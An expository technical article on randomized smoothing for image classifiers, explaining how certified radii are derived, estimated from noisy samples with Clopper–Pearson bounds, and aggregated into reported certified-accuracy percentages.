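# Approximate certified accuracy: what it measures, how sampling enters, and when comparisons between certifiers are fair

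## Certified accuracy and why smoothed classifiers can only approximate it

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and whose label an attacker cannot alter with any change up to a stated size, called the radius. Most work on it concerns image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They called the figure *approximate* certified accuracy because nobody can compute a smoothed classifier's robustness exactly. They estimated it from random samples, one image at a time, and later work on smoothed classifiers mostly does the same.

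### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label. Against an ordinary neural network that classifies images, an attacker can usually find one too small for a person to notice. Proving something about such changes requires first specifying which ones count, and that set is the threat model. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and may submit any input within a fixed distance of the original.

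For the classifiers discussed here, the distance is normally the ℓ2 (Euclidean) length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value of every pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 255 levels, the full range in a digital image, counts as 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, a hundred by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and a perturbation of length 1.0 spread evenly over all of them changes each by less than one level.

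A certificate for this threat model does not cover attacks outside it. For example, a sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot, and the ℓ2 norm of that change can easily exceed any radius certified in this literature.

### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

The older way to test a defence is to attack it and count the images whose labels don't change, but that count depends on the attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews how past defences fared. Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they hid the slopes that an attack follows but left the adversarial examples in place. Researchers got around all seven by adapting their attacks. Researchers later evaluated thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke every one. Adversarial training, which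 adds adversarial examples to the training data, has held up better, but a failed attack on such a network still shows only that this attack found no adversarial examples.

A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation in the threat model, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. The share of images that survive an attack is an upper bound on the share for which the classifier is truly robust. The share with certificates is a lower bound, subject to any small chance of error in the certificates.

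It is hard to prove directly that a trained network is robust. A verification method is complete if its failure to certify an input guarantees that an adversarial example exists. The survey by Li, Xie and Li lists complete verification as NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in the worst case. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked beyond about 100,000 activations. Incomplete methods scale further but give looser bounds. Scaling has since improved for networks built to be easy to certify, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends deterministic certificates to models with a billion parameters. Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty by certifying a different classifier built on top of the network, without analyzing the network itself.

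### The smoothed classifier

Start with any trained network f, the base classifier. Given an input x, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, ask f for a label, and repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here, "most often" refers to the true probabilities, the frequencies one would get from infinitely many noisy copies. The winning label's probability is called the top-class probability, p_A, and the runner-up's is p_B. The noise level σ is the same for every input and is part of the definition of g, so changing σ gives a different classifier even when f stays the same.

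Smoothing helps because the noise is spread out. If an attacker moves x slightly, the distribution of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old one, so the share of copies to which f assigns a given label can change only slightly. The noise is also much larger than the perturbation. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector on a 150,528-value image has a length of about 194, while the radii in question are around 1. Smoothing does not protect f when it is used without the noise. For g to work well, f has to recognise very noisy images, so researchers normally train it on noisy images.

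Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee of this kind, under the name PixelDP, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a framework for adding noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record can shift the distribution of outputs only by a bounded amount. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, so a bound on privacy loss became a bound on how far an attacker could shift the classifier's average scores. This gave them the first certificates on ImageNet. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and proved larger radii from the same class probabilities. Cohen and colleagues (2019) then found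 the largest radius those probabilities justify, which is larger than the radius from either earlier method.

### The guarantee, and why the worst case is a half-space

The theorem runs as follows. If f returns class A on the noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g returns A at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

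Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a share and returns the number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.1. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and the base network returns the right label on 97.7% of noisy copies of an input, the certified radius at that input is 1.0.

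The proof is easiest to see with two classes, A and B. After x is perturbed by δ, g still returns A as long as f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. All we know about f is the probability p_A that it returns A on a noisy copy of x. So among all base classifiers with this p_A, we look for the one that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ.

That worst classifier must assign the label A to a region that holds a share p_A of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one. The region should therefore consist of the points where the ratio of new density to old is lowest. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio at a point z is exp(aδᵀz + b), where a = 1/σ² and b does not depend on z. The ratio increases in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it, so the points with the lowest ratios form a half-space, which is everything on one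 side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical tests, shows that no other region with the same share of the old cloud holds less of the new one.

The rest is one-dimensional. To hold a share p_A of the old cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. After the move the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by the length of δ, and the share still labelled A is

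Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example above, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, the boundary is 1.0 away. A perturbation of length 0.6 leaves at least 79% of the noisy copies on the correct side, and one of length 1.0 can reduce that share to half. With more than two classes, a second half-space on the far side represents the runner-up class, and R is the perturbation length at which the two half-spaces contain equal shares of the noisy copies.

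The architecture of f and the number of pixels don't appear in the formula, so the guarantee works for networks of any size. Researchers still use it in this form. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates it as bounds that hold for any model and any x. The result is also tight, because for any perturbation longer than R there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B for which g changes its label. Proving a larger radius therefore requires more information about f than the class probabilities at x. The literature often calls the result the Neyman–Pearson certificate.

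### Exact and approximate certified accuracy

Take a test set of m inputs x_1, …, x_m with true labels c_1, …, c_m, and fix a radius r. Cohen and colleagues define an indicator for each input:

z_i = 1 if g(x_i + δ) = c_i for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r, and z_i = 0 otherwise

The certified accuracy of g at radius r is the average of the z_i. At r = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it never increases as r grows.

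Nobody can observe z_i for a smoothed neural network. What researchers can observe is the output of a certifier, a procedure that draws noisy copies of x_i, computes from them a lower confidence bound on p_A, puts that bound into the radius formula, and returns a label with a radius or else abstains. So they use a second indicator:

Y_i = 1 if the certifier returns the label c_i with a radius of at least r, and Y_i = 0 otherwise

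The approximate certified accuracy is the average of the Y_i. An abstention counts as a failure, as does a correct label whose radius is too small. The certifier bounds only the probability of false certification: if z_i = 0, then Y_i = 1 with probability at most α, the failure probability, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. There is no corresponding bound when z_i = 1, so the certifier may fail to certify any number of those inputs.

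In practice, papers often leave out the word "approximate", and the "certified accuracy" they report for a smoothed classifier is nearly always the average of the Y_i. Lecuyer and colleagues had already defined certified accuracy as the share of a test set with a correct prediction and a certified size above a threshold, and their certified sizes also came from samples. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a newer type of network, likewise computes its score from certified radii and calls it certified accuracy.

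### Why nobody can compute p_A

Computing p_A exactly requires finding the region where f returns class A and calculating the probability that a Gaussian sample centered at x falls inside it. This is easy for some classifiers, such as linear ones. If f has a linear boundary wᵀx + b = 0, the region is a half-space, p_A equals Φ(|wᵀx + b| / (σ‖w‖)), and the certified radius is exactly the distance from x to the boundary. A deep network divides a 150,528-dimensional input space into an enormous number of pieces, and no formula is available for the total probability of those assigned to class A.

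Complexity theory suggests that this will not change for networks in general. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the inputs on which a network violates a given property is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete problem. Their exact algorithm repeatedly splits the input space in two until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and they found that it could not handle even moderately large networks. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, point out that this counting problem is the special case of computing probabilities when inputs are uniformly distributed, so computing probabilities over a network's outputs is #P-hard in general.

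These are worst-case results, and Boetius and colleagues point out that they do not determine which instances can be solved in practice. Their own algorithm computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on such probabilities, and it solves a robustness benchmark for an aircraft collision-avoidance network in 21 seconds on average. However, that network has five inputs, far fewer than a network that classifies photographs.

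Another route is to replace f near x with a simpler function. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) analytically propagates the noise through a locally linear version of the network, and reports that this makes certification nearly ten times faster. However, the linearised network's class probabilities certify f only with a bound on the difference between the two functions. Sampling needs no such bound because each noisy copy is drawn independently from the true distribution. The number of copies labelled A therefore follows a binomial distribution with parameter p_A, which gives a lower bound on p_A at any chosen confidence level.

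### Three gaps between the score and the truth

A user of g wants to know the probability that g is both correct and robust at radius r on a new input from the same source as the test set. The reported percentage differs from that probability for three reasons, which do not all shift it in the same direction.

**The certified radius can be smaller than the true robust radius.** Even with the exact p_A and p_B, the theorem certifies only the radius that is safe for the worst base classifier with those probabilities, and the real f is almost never that classifier. Cohen and colleagues show how large the gap can be with a one-dimensional example. Let σ = 1, and let f return −1 on the interval [−t, t] and +1 everywhere else. Choose t so that Gaussian noise centred at 0 lands in the interval slightly less than half the time; t = 0.613 gives about 46%. Noise centred anywhere else lands there less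 often, so −1 never wins a majority and g returns +1 on the whole line. Its true robust radius is therefore infinite. At x = 0, though, p_A is only 0.54, and the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1. As t approaches the value at which the noise lands in the interval exactly half the time, the certified radius shrinks to zero.

The example works because p_A = 0.54 is consistent with two situations. The input might lie just beside a boundary with the other class on the far side, or it might lie in the middle of a small island of the other class, where every move raises p_A. The theorem uses only p_A, so it has to allow for the boundary case. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) formally defines the shortfall by comparing the probability that the certificate guarantees after an attack with the probability guaranteed by a "perfect" certificate that uses full knowledge of f.

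Looseness always lowers the reported figure, but it is hard to say by how much for a real network, since the true radius is unknown. Li and colleagues saw a noticeable gap between their certified bounds and their classifiers' accuracy under real attacks, and they left open whether the bounds were too low or the attacks too weak. The bounds were certainly too low to some extent, because the tight theorem improved on them a few months later with no change to the classifiers. Looseness therefore affects comparisons, since two certificates can give different scores to the same g even though its robustness is the same.

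**The certifier estimates p_A from samples.** It computes the radius from a lower confidence bound on p_A. On nearly every input this bound is below the true p_A, which makes the radius smaller, so an input whose true radius is just above r will often not count as certified at r. This lowers the approximate certified accuracy. On a small fraction of inputs the bound is above the true p_A, and the certifier may return a radius that the theorem does not support, which raises the accuracy. The failure probability α limits how often this happens, and with α = 0.001 the expected increase is at most 0.1 percentage points. Taking more samples reduces the downward error but does not remove the upward one, because α does not depend on the number of samples.

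**The test set is finite.** Even the exact average of the z_i would describe only the images tested, and a different draw from the same source could give a higher or lower figure. Ordinary accuracy has the same problem, but certification makes it worse because each image takes so long that researchers test fewer of them. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. On ImageNet, where each image took 110 seconds, they certified every hundredth image of the validation set, 500 in all. With 500 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the images g classifies in use resemble the test images. Lecuyer and colleagues used the test set as a stand-in because the field had not agreed on which inputs are plausible in deployment. A certificate for a test image covers only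 the points within its radius of that image.

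## Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues call their certifier CERTIFY. It takes a base classifier f, an image x, a noise level σ and a failure probability α, and it works in four steps:

1. Draw n₀ = 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent label as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them f gives the guessed label. Call this count K.
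3. From K, compute a lower confidence bound L on the true probability of the guessed label.
4. If L is above 1/2, return the guessed label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

A hundred copies are enough for the guess because f usually gives most copies of an image the same label. A wrong guess usually just leaves the image uncertified. If f returns "cat" on 60% of the noisy copies and "dog" on 40%, the first batch will favour "dog" about 2% of the time. "Dog" then gets about 40,000 of the 100,000 votes in the second batch. At α = 0.001 it would need about 50,490 for L to exceed 1/2, so the procedure abstains.

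The radius formula also contains p_B, which CERTIFY sets to 1 − L. All other labels together have at most that probability, so no single one can have more. The radius then takes the two-class form, σΦ⁻¹(L). Cohen and colleagues defend this choice by observing that votes outside the top class mostly go to one runner-up.

The choice reduces the certified radius when the votes for other classes are spread out. If the top class has probability 0.45 and every other class at most 0.10, the theorem supports a radius of 0.58σ, but CERTIFY abstains because 0.45 is below 1/2. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) reports that bounding p_A and p_B separately raised the average radius over the test images from 0.50 to 0.61 for a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, using the same classifier and total α.

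Separate bounds must split the failure probability α. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) assigns part of α to p_A and the rest to p_B, and searches a grid of splits for the one that gives the largest radius. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides α among all the intervals. Choosing the split after looking at the counts requires a further correction, because each split tried is another chance to be wrong.

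### The Clopper–Pearson bound

K follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p, the unknown probability of the guessed label. To turn K into a bound, Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in using a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934:

L = the value of p at which P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ K) = α

If the true p were smaller than L, fewer than one run in a thousand would give a count of K or more. When K = 0, L is 0.

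Whatever the true p is, L exceeds it with probability at most α. L exceeds p only if K is so high that P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ K) is below α. The counts with this property form the upper tail of the binomial distribution, and their total probability is below α.

Software computes L as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and n − K + 1. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) gives L in this form and uses the same two-batch sampling procedure to certify perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints for recognising copies of an image.

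A cruder bound, such as Hoeffding's inequality, would give much smaller radii. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a fixed margin of √(ln(1/α)/2n), or 0.0059 at the standard settings, from any observed share. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) compares it with Clopper–Pearson for a point where all 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 1.26 and Clopper–Pearson gives 1.9. The Clopper–Pearson margin shrinks as the share approaches 1, where Φ⁻¹ is steepest and a small change in L changes the radius most.

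### Why the certificate holds with probability 1 − α

Cohen and colleagues prove that CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α. The second batch is independent of the first, so for any label the first batch suggests, K is binomial with that label's true probability p, and L ≤ p with probability at least 1 − α. When L ≤ p, any certificate the procedure returns is correct. The procedure abstains unless L is above 1/2, in which case p is too. The suggested label is then the true top class, every other label has probability at most 1 − L, and the theorem guarantees the radius σΦ⁻¹(L).

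Treating K as binomial requires fresh copies. If we used the same copies to choose the label and to count how often it appears, the count would tend to be too high, because we would have chosen the label that did best in those copies. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, call this the winner's curse. For example, a candidate who leads a poll has probably polled above their true support.

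When two labels each have a true probability of exactly 1/2, neither should be certified. If the label is fixed in advance, L exceeds 1/2 with probability at most 0.001. If the procedure picks the leading label from the same copies, it issues a false certificate whenever L exceeds 1/2 by chance for either label, so the limit doubles to 0.002. This is the worst case, because a label needs more than half the votes to be certified and at most two labels can have a true share near half. A certifier could therefore reuse its samples if it ran at α/2, but using a separate batch of 100 copies to pick the label adds only 0.1% to the number of copies.

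The guarantee limits the probability that a run of CERTIFY issues a false certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are false. For example, if an image's top two labels are exactly tied, CERTIFY abstains at least 99.9% of the time, but every certificate it does issue is false. The number of copies must also be fixed in advance, because drawing more after a disappointing count gives the bound another chance to fail.

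The proof also assumes that f treats each copy independently of earlier ones and that the computer adds the noise exactly. Voráček and Hein built classifiers that break the second assumption by detecting rounding errors, and these receive false certificates. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave nearly the same results as the usual one.

### A worked example: 99,000 votes

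Take σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 fresh copies get the guessed label. The observed share is 0.99. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the p for which 99,000 or more votes have probability 0.001:

L ≈ 0.98899

Φ⁻¹(L) ≈ 2.290

R = 0.5 × 2.290 ≈ 1.145

If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.163. Estimating p_A reduces this image's radius by 0.018, or about 1.6%. Hoeffding's inequality would have reduced it by five times as much, to 1.07.

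Sampling error therefore has little effect on whether an image like this one counts as certified. It changes the result only at radii between 1.145 and 1.163. The choice of α also matters little, and Cohen and colleagues found that their ImageNet scores were not very sensitive to it.

### The largest radius the procedure can return

The picture changes when f gives nearly every copy the same label. The best possible outcome is K = n. The probability that all n copies agree is pⁿ, so the bound solves pⁿ = α, and

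L = α^(1/n), R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

At the standard settings, α^(1/n) is 0.999931 and R_max is 3.81σ. No image can get a larger radius, even if f returns the same label on every input and g is therefore robust at any distance. If f gives just one of the 100,000 copies a different label, the radius drops to 3.74σ.

This limit causes the sudden drop in published curves. Certified accuracy plotted against the radius declines gradually and then falls to zero at 3.81σ, because all the images that were still certified reach the limit together. The scores that Cohen and colleagues report on either side of it fit the formula:

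| Test set | σ | Limit, 3.81σ | Last score below the limit | Next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 60% at radius 0.25 | 0% at 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 25% at radius 0.75 | 0% at 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 1.91 | 29% at radius 1.5 | 0% at 2.0 |

A certified accuracy of zero at a radius beyond the limit therefore gives no information about the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, a quarter of the test images are certified at 0.75. Many of them may well be robust at 1.0, but that radius is beyond the limit, so no sampling result could have certified them there. Comparing two classifiers at a radius beyond the limit for one of them compares their noise levels and sample counts.

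The formula also reveals an error in the paper's summary table for ImageNet. The table lists σ = 0.50 as the best noise level at radius 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy and 57% standard accuracy, but the procedure cannot return a radius of 2.0 at σ = 0.50. The detailed table in the appendix gives 0% certified accuracy for that noise level and radius. It lists the 19% under σ = 1.00, where standard accuracy is 44%.

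Raising the limit takes many more samples. To reach a radius of kσ when every copy agrees, n must be at least ln α / ln Φ(k). With α = 0.001, that is 40 copies for 1σ, about 300 for 2σ, 5,100 for 3σ, 218,000 for 4σ and 24 million for 5σ. Cohen and colleagues remark that certifying 4σ with 99.9% confidence requires about 10⁵ samples, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) repeats the figure. The order of magnitude is right, but no image can be certified at 4σ with exactly 10⁵ samples.

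Changing α has much less effect. Reducing it a thousandfold, to one in a million, would lower the limit with 100,000 copies only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

### Voráček's randomized bound

Voráček points out that the Clopper–Pearson interval is conservative, meaning that it fails less often than α allows, although statisticians often call it "exact". K, and therefore L, can take only n + 1 values. The chance that L exceeds p equals α at no more than n + 1 values of p and is smaller at all others.

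Voráček's example uses two samples and α = 0.05. The lower bound L is then 0, 0.025 or 0.224, depending on whether none, one or both of the samples get the label. If the true p is 0.1, L is too high only when both do, which has probability 0.01, although α allows 0.05. If p is above 0.224, L can never be too high. At the standard settings, the same is true for every p above 0.999931, so for the images that f classifies most consistently, the failure probability is 0, although 0.001 is allowed.

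The remedy is to add a random number. After counting K, draw W uniformly between 0 and 1, and let L be the value of p that solves

P(Binomial(n, p) > K) + W · P(Binomial(n, p) = K) = α

With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound for K, and with W = 0 it is the ordinary bound for K + 1. Values of W in between give bounds between these two, and the chance that L is too high becomes exactly α. In the two-sample example with p = 0.5, L is too high only if both samples get the label (probability 0.25) and W is below 0.2 (probability 0.2), so the chance is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Voráček proves that this bound is optimal, meaning that no other bound with the same guarantee rules out values below the true p more often.

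For most images the improvement is negligible. With 99,000 votes, moving from K to K + 1 changes the radius in the worked example by about 0.0002. The improvement is larger near p_A = 1. When all copies agree, the equation gives L = (α/W)^(1/n), so the limit of 3.81σ becomes a minimum. Half of such images get a radius above 3.84σ, one in ten above 3.91σ, and one in a hundred above 4.07σ. If W is at or below α, L reaches 1 and the radius is infinite. An exact bound must be too high with probability 0.001 even when p is extremely close to 1, so it must occasionally reach 1.

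In Voráček's CIFAR-10 experiment, the two bounds likewise differ most at the far end of the curve, where the ordinary one causes the sudden drop. The gain comes entirely from the choice of bound, since f, σ and the number of copies stay the same. The drawback is that two runs with identical counts can return different radii. Redrawing W until the radius looks good invalidates the guarantee.

### The certificate describes g, which nobody can run

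All of this certifies g, which depends on the true probabilities. A deployed system can only base its answer on the votes of a finite number of noisy copies, so its answer is random. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, stress that the certificate applies to a theoretical classifier, which the practical one matches only as the number of copies goes to infinity. If two labels are exactly tied under the noise, a majority vote can change from one call to the next no matter how many copies it uses.

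Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure, PREDICT, which predicts a label without certifying it. It classifies n noisy copies of the image and counts the two most frequent labels, n_A and n_B. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly give n_A heads in n_A + n_B tosses. If the two-sided p-value is at most α, it returns the leading label; otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

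PREDICT uses the same copies to pick the leader and to test it, which CERTIFY must not do. To make up for this, PREDICT uses a two-sided test, whereas a one-sided test would be enough with a fresh sample. Hung and Fithian illustrate the two-sided test with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which the leader had 276 votes and the runner-up 214. If the two were really tied, the probability of their 490 votes splitting at least this unevenly, in either direction, would be 0.006. Hung and Fithian prove that this comparison is a valid test of whether the leader is truly ahead, however many other candidates there are.

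Since PREDICT needs no precise estimate of p_A, it can use far fewer copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues measured these rates:

| Copies | Abstains | Returns the true label | Returns a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 69% | 30% |

(A sentence in the appendix gives 4% for 10,000 copies, but the table beside it and the main text both give 1%.) A prediction with 100 copies takes 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. Going from 10,000 copies to 100 lowers accuracy by only four points, because most of the extra abstentions fall on images that g labels wrongly anyway.

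Those rates are for ordinary test images. An attacker can look for a perturbation δ within the certified radius for which just over half the noisy copies get the correct label and just under half get a rival label. At x + δ, g still returns the correct label and the certificate is true, but PREDICT often abstains because the vote is nearly tied.

For example, the image with 99,000 votes has a certified radius of 1.145. If f is the worst case that the theorem allows, a perturbation of length 1.0 can reduce the correct label's share to 61%. With 100 copies and two labels, PREDICT requires 67 votes for the leader, so it would abstain about 85% of the time. With 10,000 copies, the leader needs only about 52% of the votes, so PREDICT would almost always answer. To make it abstain half the time, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.93 with 100 copies and 1.12 with 10,000.

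Cohen and colleagues suggest a stricter certificate for users who worry about this, one that guarantees the correct label a clear margin. The half-space argument gives it directly. The label keeps at least a share q of the noisy copies for every perturbation up to

σ(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(q))

For q = 0.8, which is enough for PREDICT to answer reliably with 100 copies, the example image's radius falls from 1.145 to 0.72. The certified accuracies in their paper use the larger radius, which is the one for g.

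How serious an abstention is depends on what happens next. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that a system which abstains must hand the input to a fallback, such as a human operator, and that an attacker who can trigger abstentions can overload the fallback.

The randomness of the deployed predictor can also hinder attackers. Maho and colleagues tested smoothed ImageNet classifiers against three attacks that use only the returned labels, with 200 images and up to 2,000 queries each. Successful perturbations were at least 30 times longer than the certified radii. All three attacks did worse when the predictor used fewer copies, because each searches for the exact point where the label changes, and random answers make that point harder to locate. Large certified radii require many copies, so the settings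 that produced the best certificates were not the most resistant to these attacks. An attacker who knows the network's weights could probably find shorter perturbations, so the factor of 30 reflects both weak attacks and a conservative certificate.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that returns one fixed label with probability 0.75 on every input. Every input gets a certificate, with a radius of 0.67σ if p_A is known, even though the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy excludes wrong labels, but a deployed system has no true label to check against, and the image it receives may already have been attacked. In that case the certificate may show only that g's wrong answer is stable.

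## From 500 certified images to one reported percentage

Cohen and colleagues ran CERTIFY on 500 ImageNet validation images with σ = 0.25 and counted about 245 successes at radius 0.5 (243 to 247, allowing for rounding), which they reported as 49%. CERTIFY's guarantee, with its failure probability of α = 0.001, covers one image at a time, so a guarantee about the percentage requires a further step. That step depends on whether the percentage is meant to describe those 500 images, ImageNet images in general, or the method that produced the network.

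### A lower bound for the 500 images

Start with the 500 images and keep the network fixed, so that the only randomness is the noise CERTIFY draws. Call an image good if g is correct and robust at radius r there, and bad otherwise. Of the m test images, m_good are good and m_bad are bad, and nobody knows either number. The true certified accuracy is m_good/m. What we observe is Y, the number of images that CERTIFY counts as successes, which is made up of Y_good good images and Y_bad bad ones. Since Y_good cannot exceed m_good,

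m_good ≥ Y − Y_bad

and we only need an upper limit on Y_bad, the number of mistaken successes.

Each bad image contributes to Y_bad with probability at most α, independently of the others. Y_bad therefore has a mean of at most αm_bad and a variance of at most α(1 − α)m_bad. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities can rise above its mean. Here it gives, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

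Y_bad ≤ αm_bad + √(2m_bad α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3

The new quantity ρ is the allowed chance that the bound on the percentage is wrong, whereas α applies to a single certificate. Because m_bad is unknown, Cohen and colleagues replace it with m − m_good in the first term and with the larger number m under the square root. Solving for m_good and dividing by m gives their Theorem 6:

m_good/m ≥ (1/(1 − α)) · (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m))

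For the ImageNet figure, Y/m = 0.49, m = 500 and α = ρ = 0.001. The three subtracted terms are 0.0010, 0.0053 and 0.0046, so the bound is (0.49 − 0.0109)/0.999, or about 0.480. With probability at least 99.9%, g is correct and robust at radius 0.5 on at least 48% of the 500 images. Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected curves for this classifier, found that they almost overlap, and reported the uncorrected figures for simplicity.

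The correction is this small only because α is small. If the observed score is 49% and ρ = 0.001, Theorem 6 gives these lower bounds:

| α | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42.0% | 45.4% |
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| 0.001 | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| 0.000001 | 48.5% | 49.0% |

The number of points subtracted hardly depends on the score, so low scores fall by a larger proportion. The 12% that Cohen and colleagues report at radius 3.0 becomes 10.9%, and a score of 1% would give no guarantee.

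Bernstein's inequality is also loose when the expected number of mistakes is this low. With 500 images and α = 0.001, Y_bad behaves at worst like a binomial count with a mean of 0.5, which has about a 0.0002 chance of exceeding 4. Except with that probability, at least 241 of the 245 successes are genuine, which gives 48.2%. The real number of mistakes is probably lower, because a bad image's chance of a mistaken success is close to α only if its p_A is just below the value needed for radius r. Most bad images have a p_A far below that value, which makes a mistaken success practically impossible.

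### Making every certificate hold at once

Theorem 6 subtracts an allowance for a few false certificates. The alternative is to make α small enough that there are probably none. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With 500 images at α = 0.001, that sum is 0.5, which is too high to be useful. Certifying each image at α = 0.001/500 = 0.000002 lowers the sum to 0.001. Then, with probability at least 99.9%, every certificate is true, and the approximate certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true certified accuracy without any subtraction.

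The smaller α lowers the score only slightly. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires L to be at least Φ(2) = 0.97725. An image reaches this with about 97,870 of the 100,000 votes when α = 0.001, and with about 97,940 when α = 0.000002. Only images with counts between those two numbers drop out of the score. For an image that just qualified at the larger α, the radius shrinks from 0.500 to about 0.497. This classifier's score falls from 67% at radius 0 to 49% at radius 0.5, an average of 0.36 points per 0.01 of radius, so the smaller α lowers the score by roughly 0.1 points, which is less than one image in 500.

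For 500 images, the union bound lowers the reported percentage by about a tenth as much as Theorem 6 does, and it gives a stronger guarantee. It needs no new noisy copies, since L can be recomputed from saved vote counts.

The union bound loses its advantage over Theorem 6 on larger test sets. With 10,000 images, it needs α = 0.0000001, which reduces the marginal radius by about 0.0045. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the score falls from 61% at radius 0.25 to 42% at radius 0.5, so this reduction lowers the score by about 0.3 points, compared with 0.2 for Theorem 6. The union bound also lowers scores substantially near the largest radius that CERTIFY can return. At α = 0.000002, that limit drops from 3.81σ to 3.65σ, so with σ = 0.25 every score between radii 0.91 and 0.95 becomes zero.

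### One radius or the whole curve

Theorem 6 holds at a single radius fixed in advance. Cohen and colleagues describe their corrected curve as valid "pointwise", meaning that each point has its own 0.1% chance of being too high. If someone scans the curve and quotes the radius where a method looks best, the stated guarantee no longer applies.

One remedy is to divide ρ by the number of radii. For the seven radii in the detailed ImageNet results, this lowers the bound at radius 0.5 from 48.0% to 47.8%, but the correction covers only those seven.

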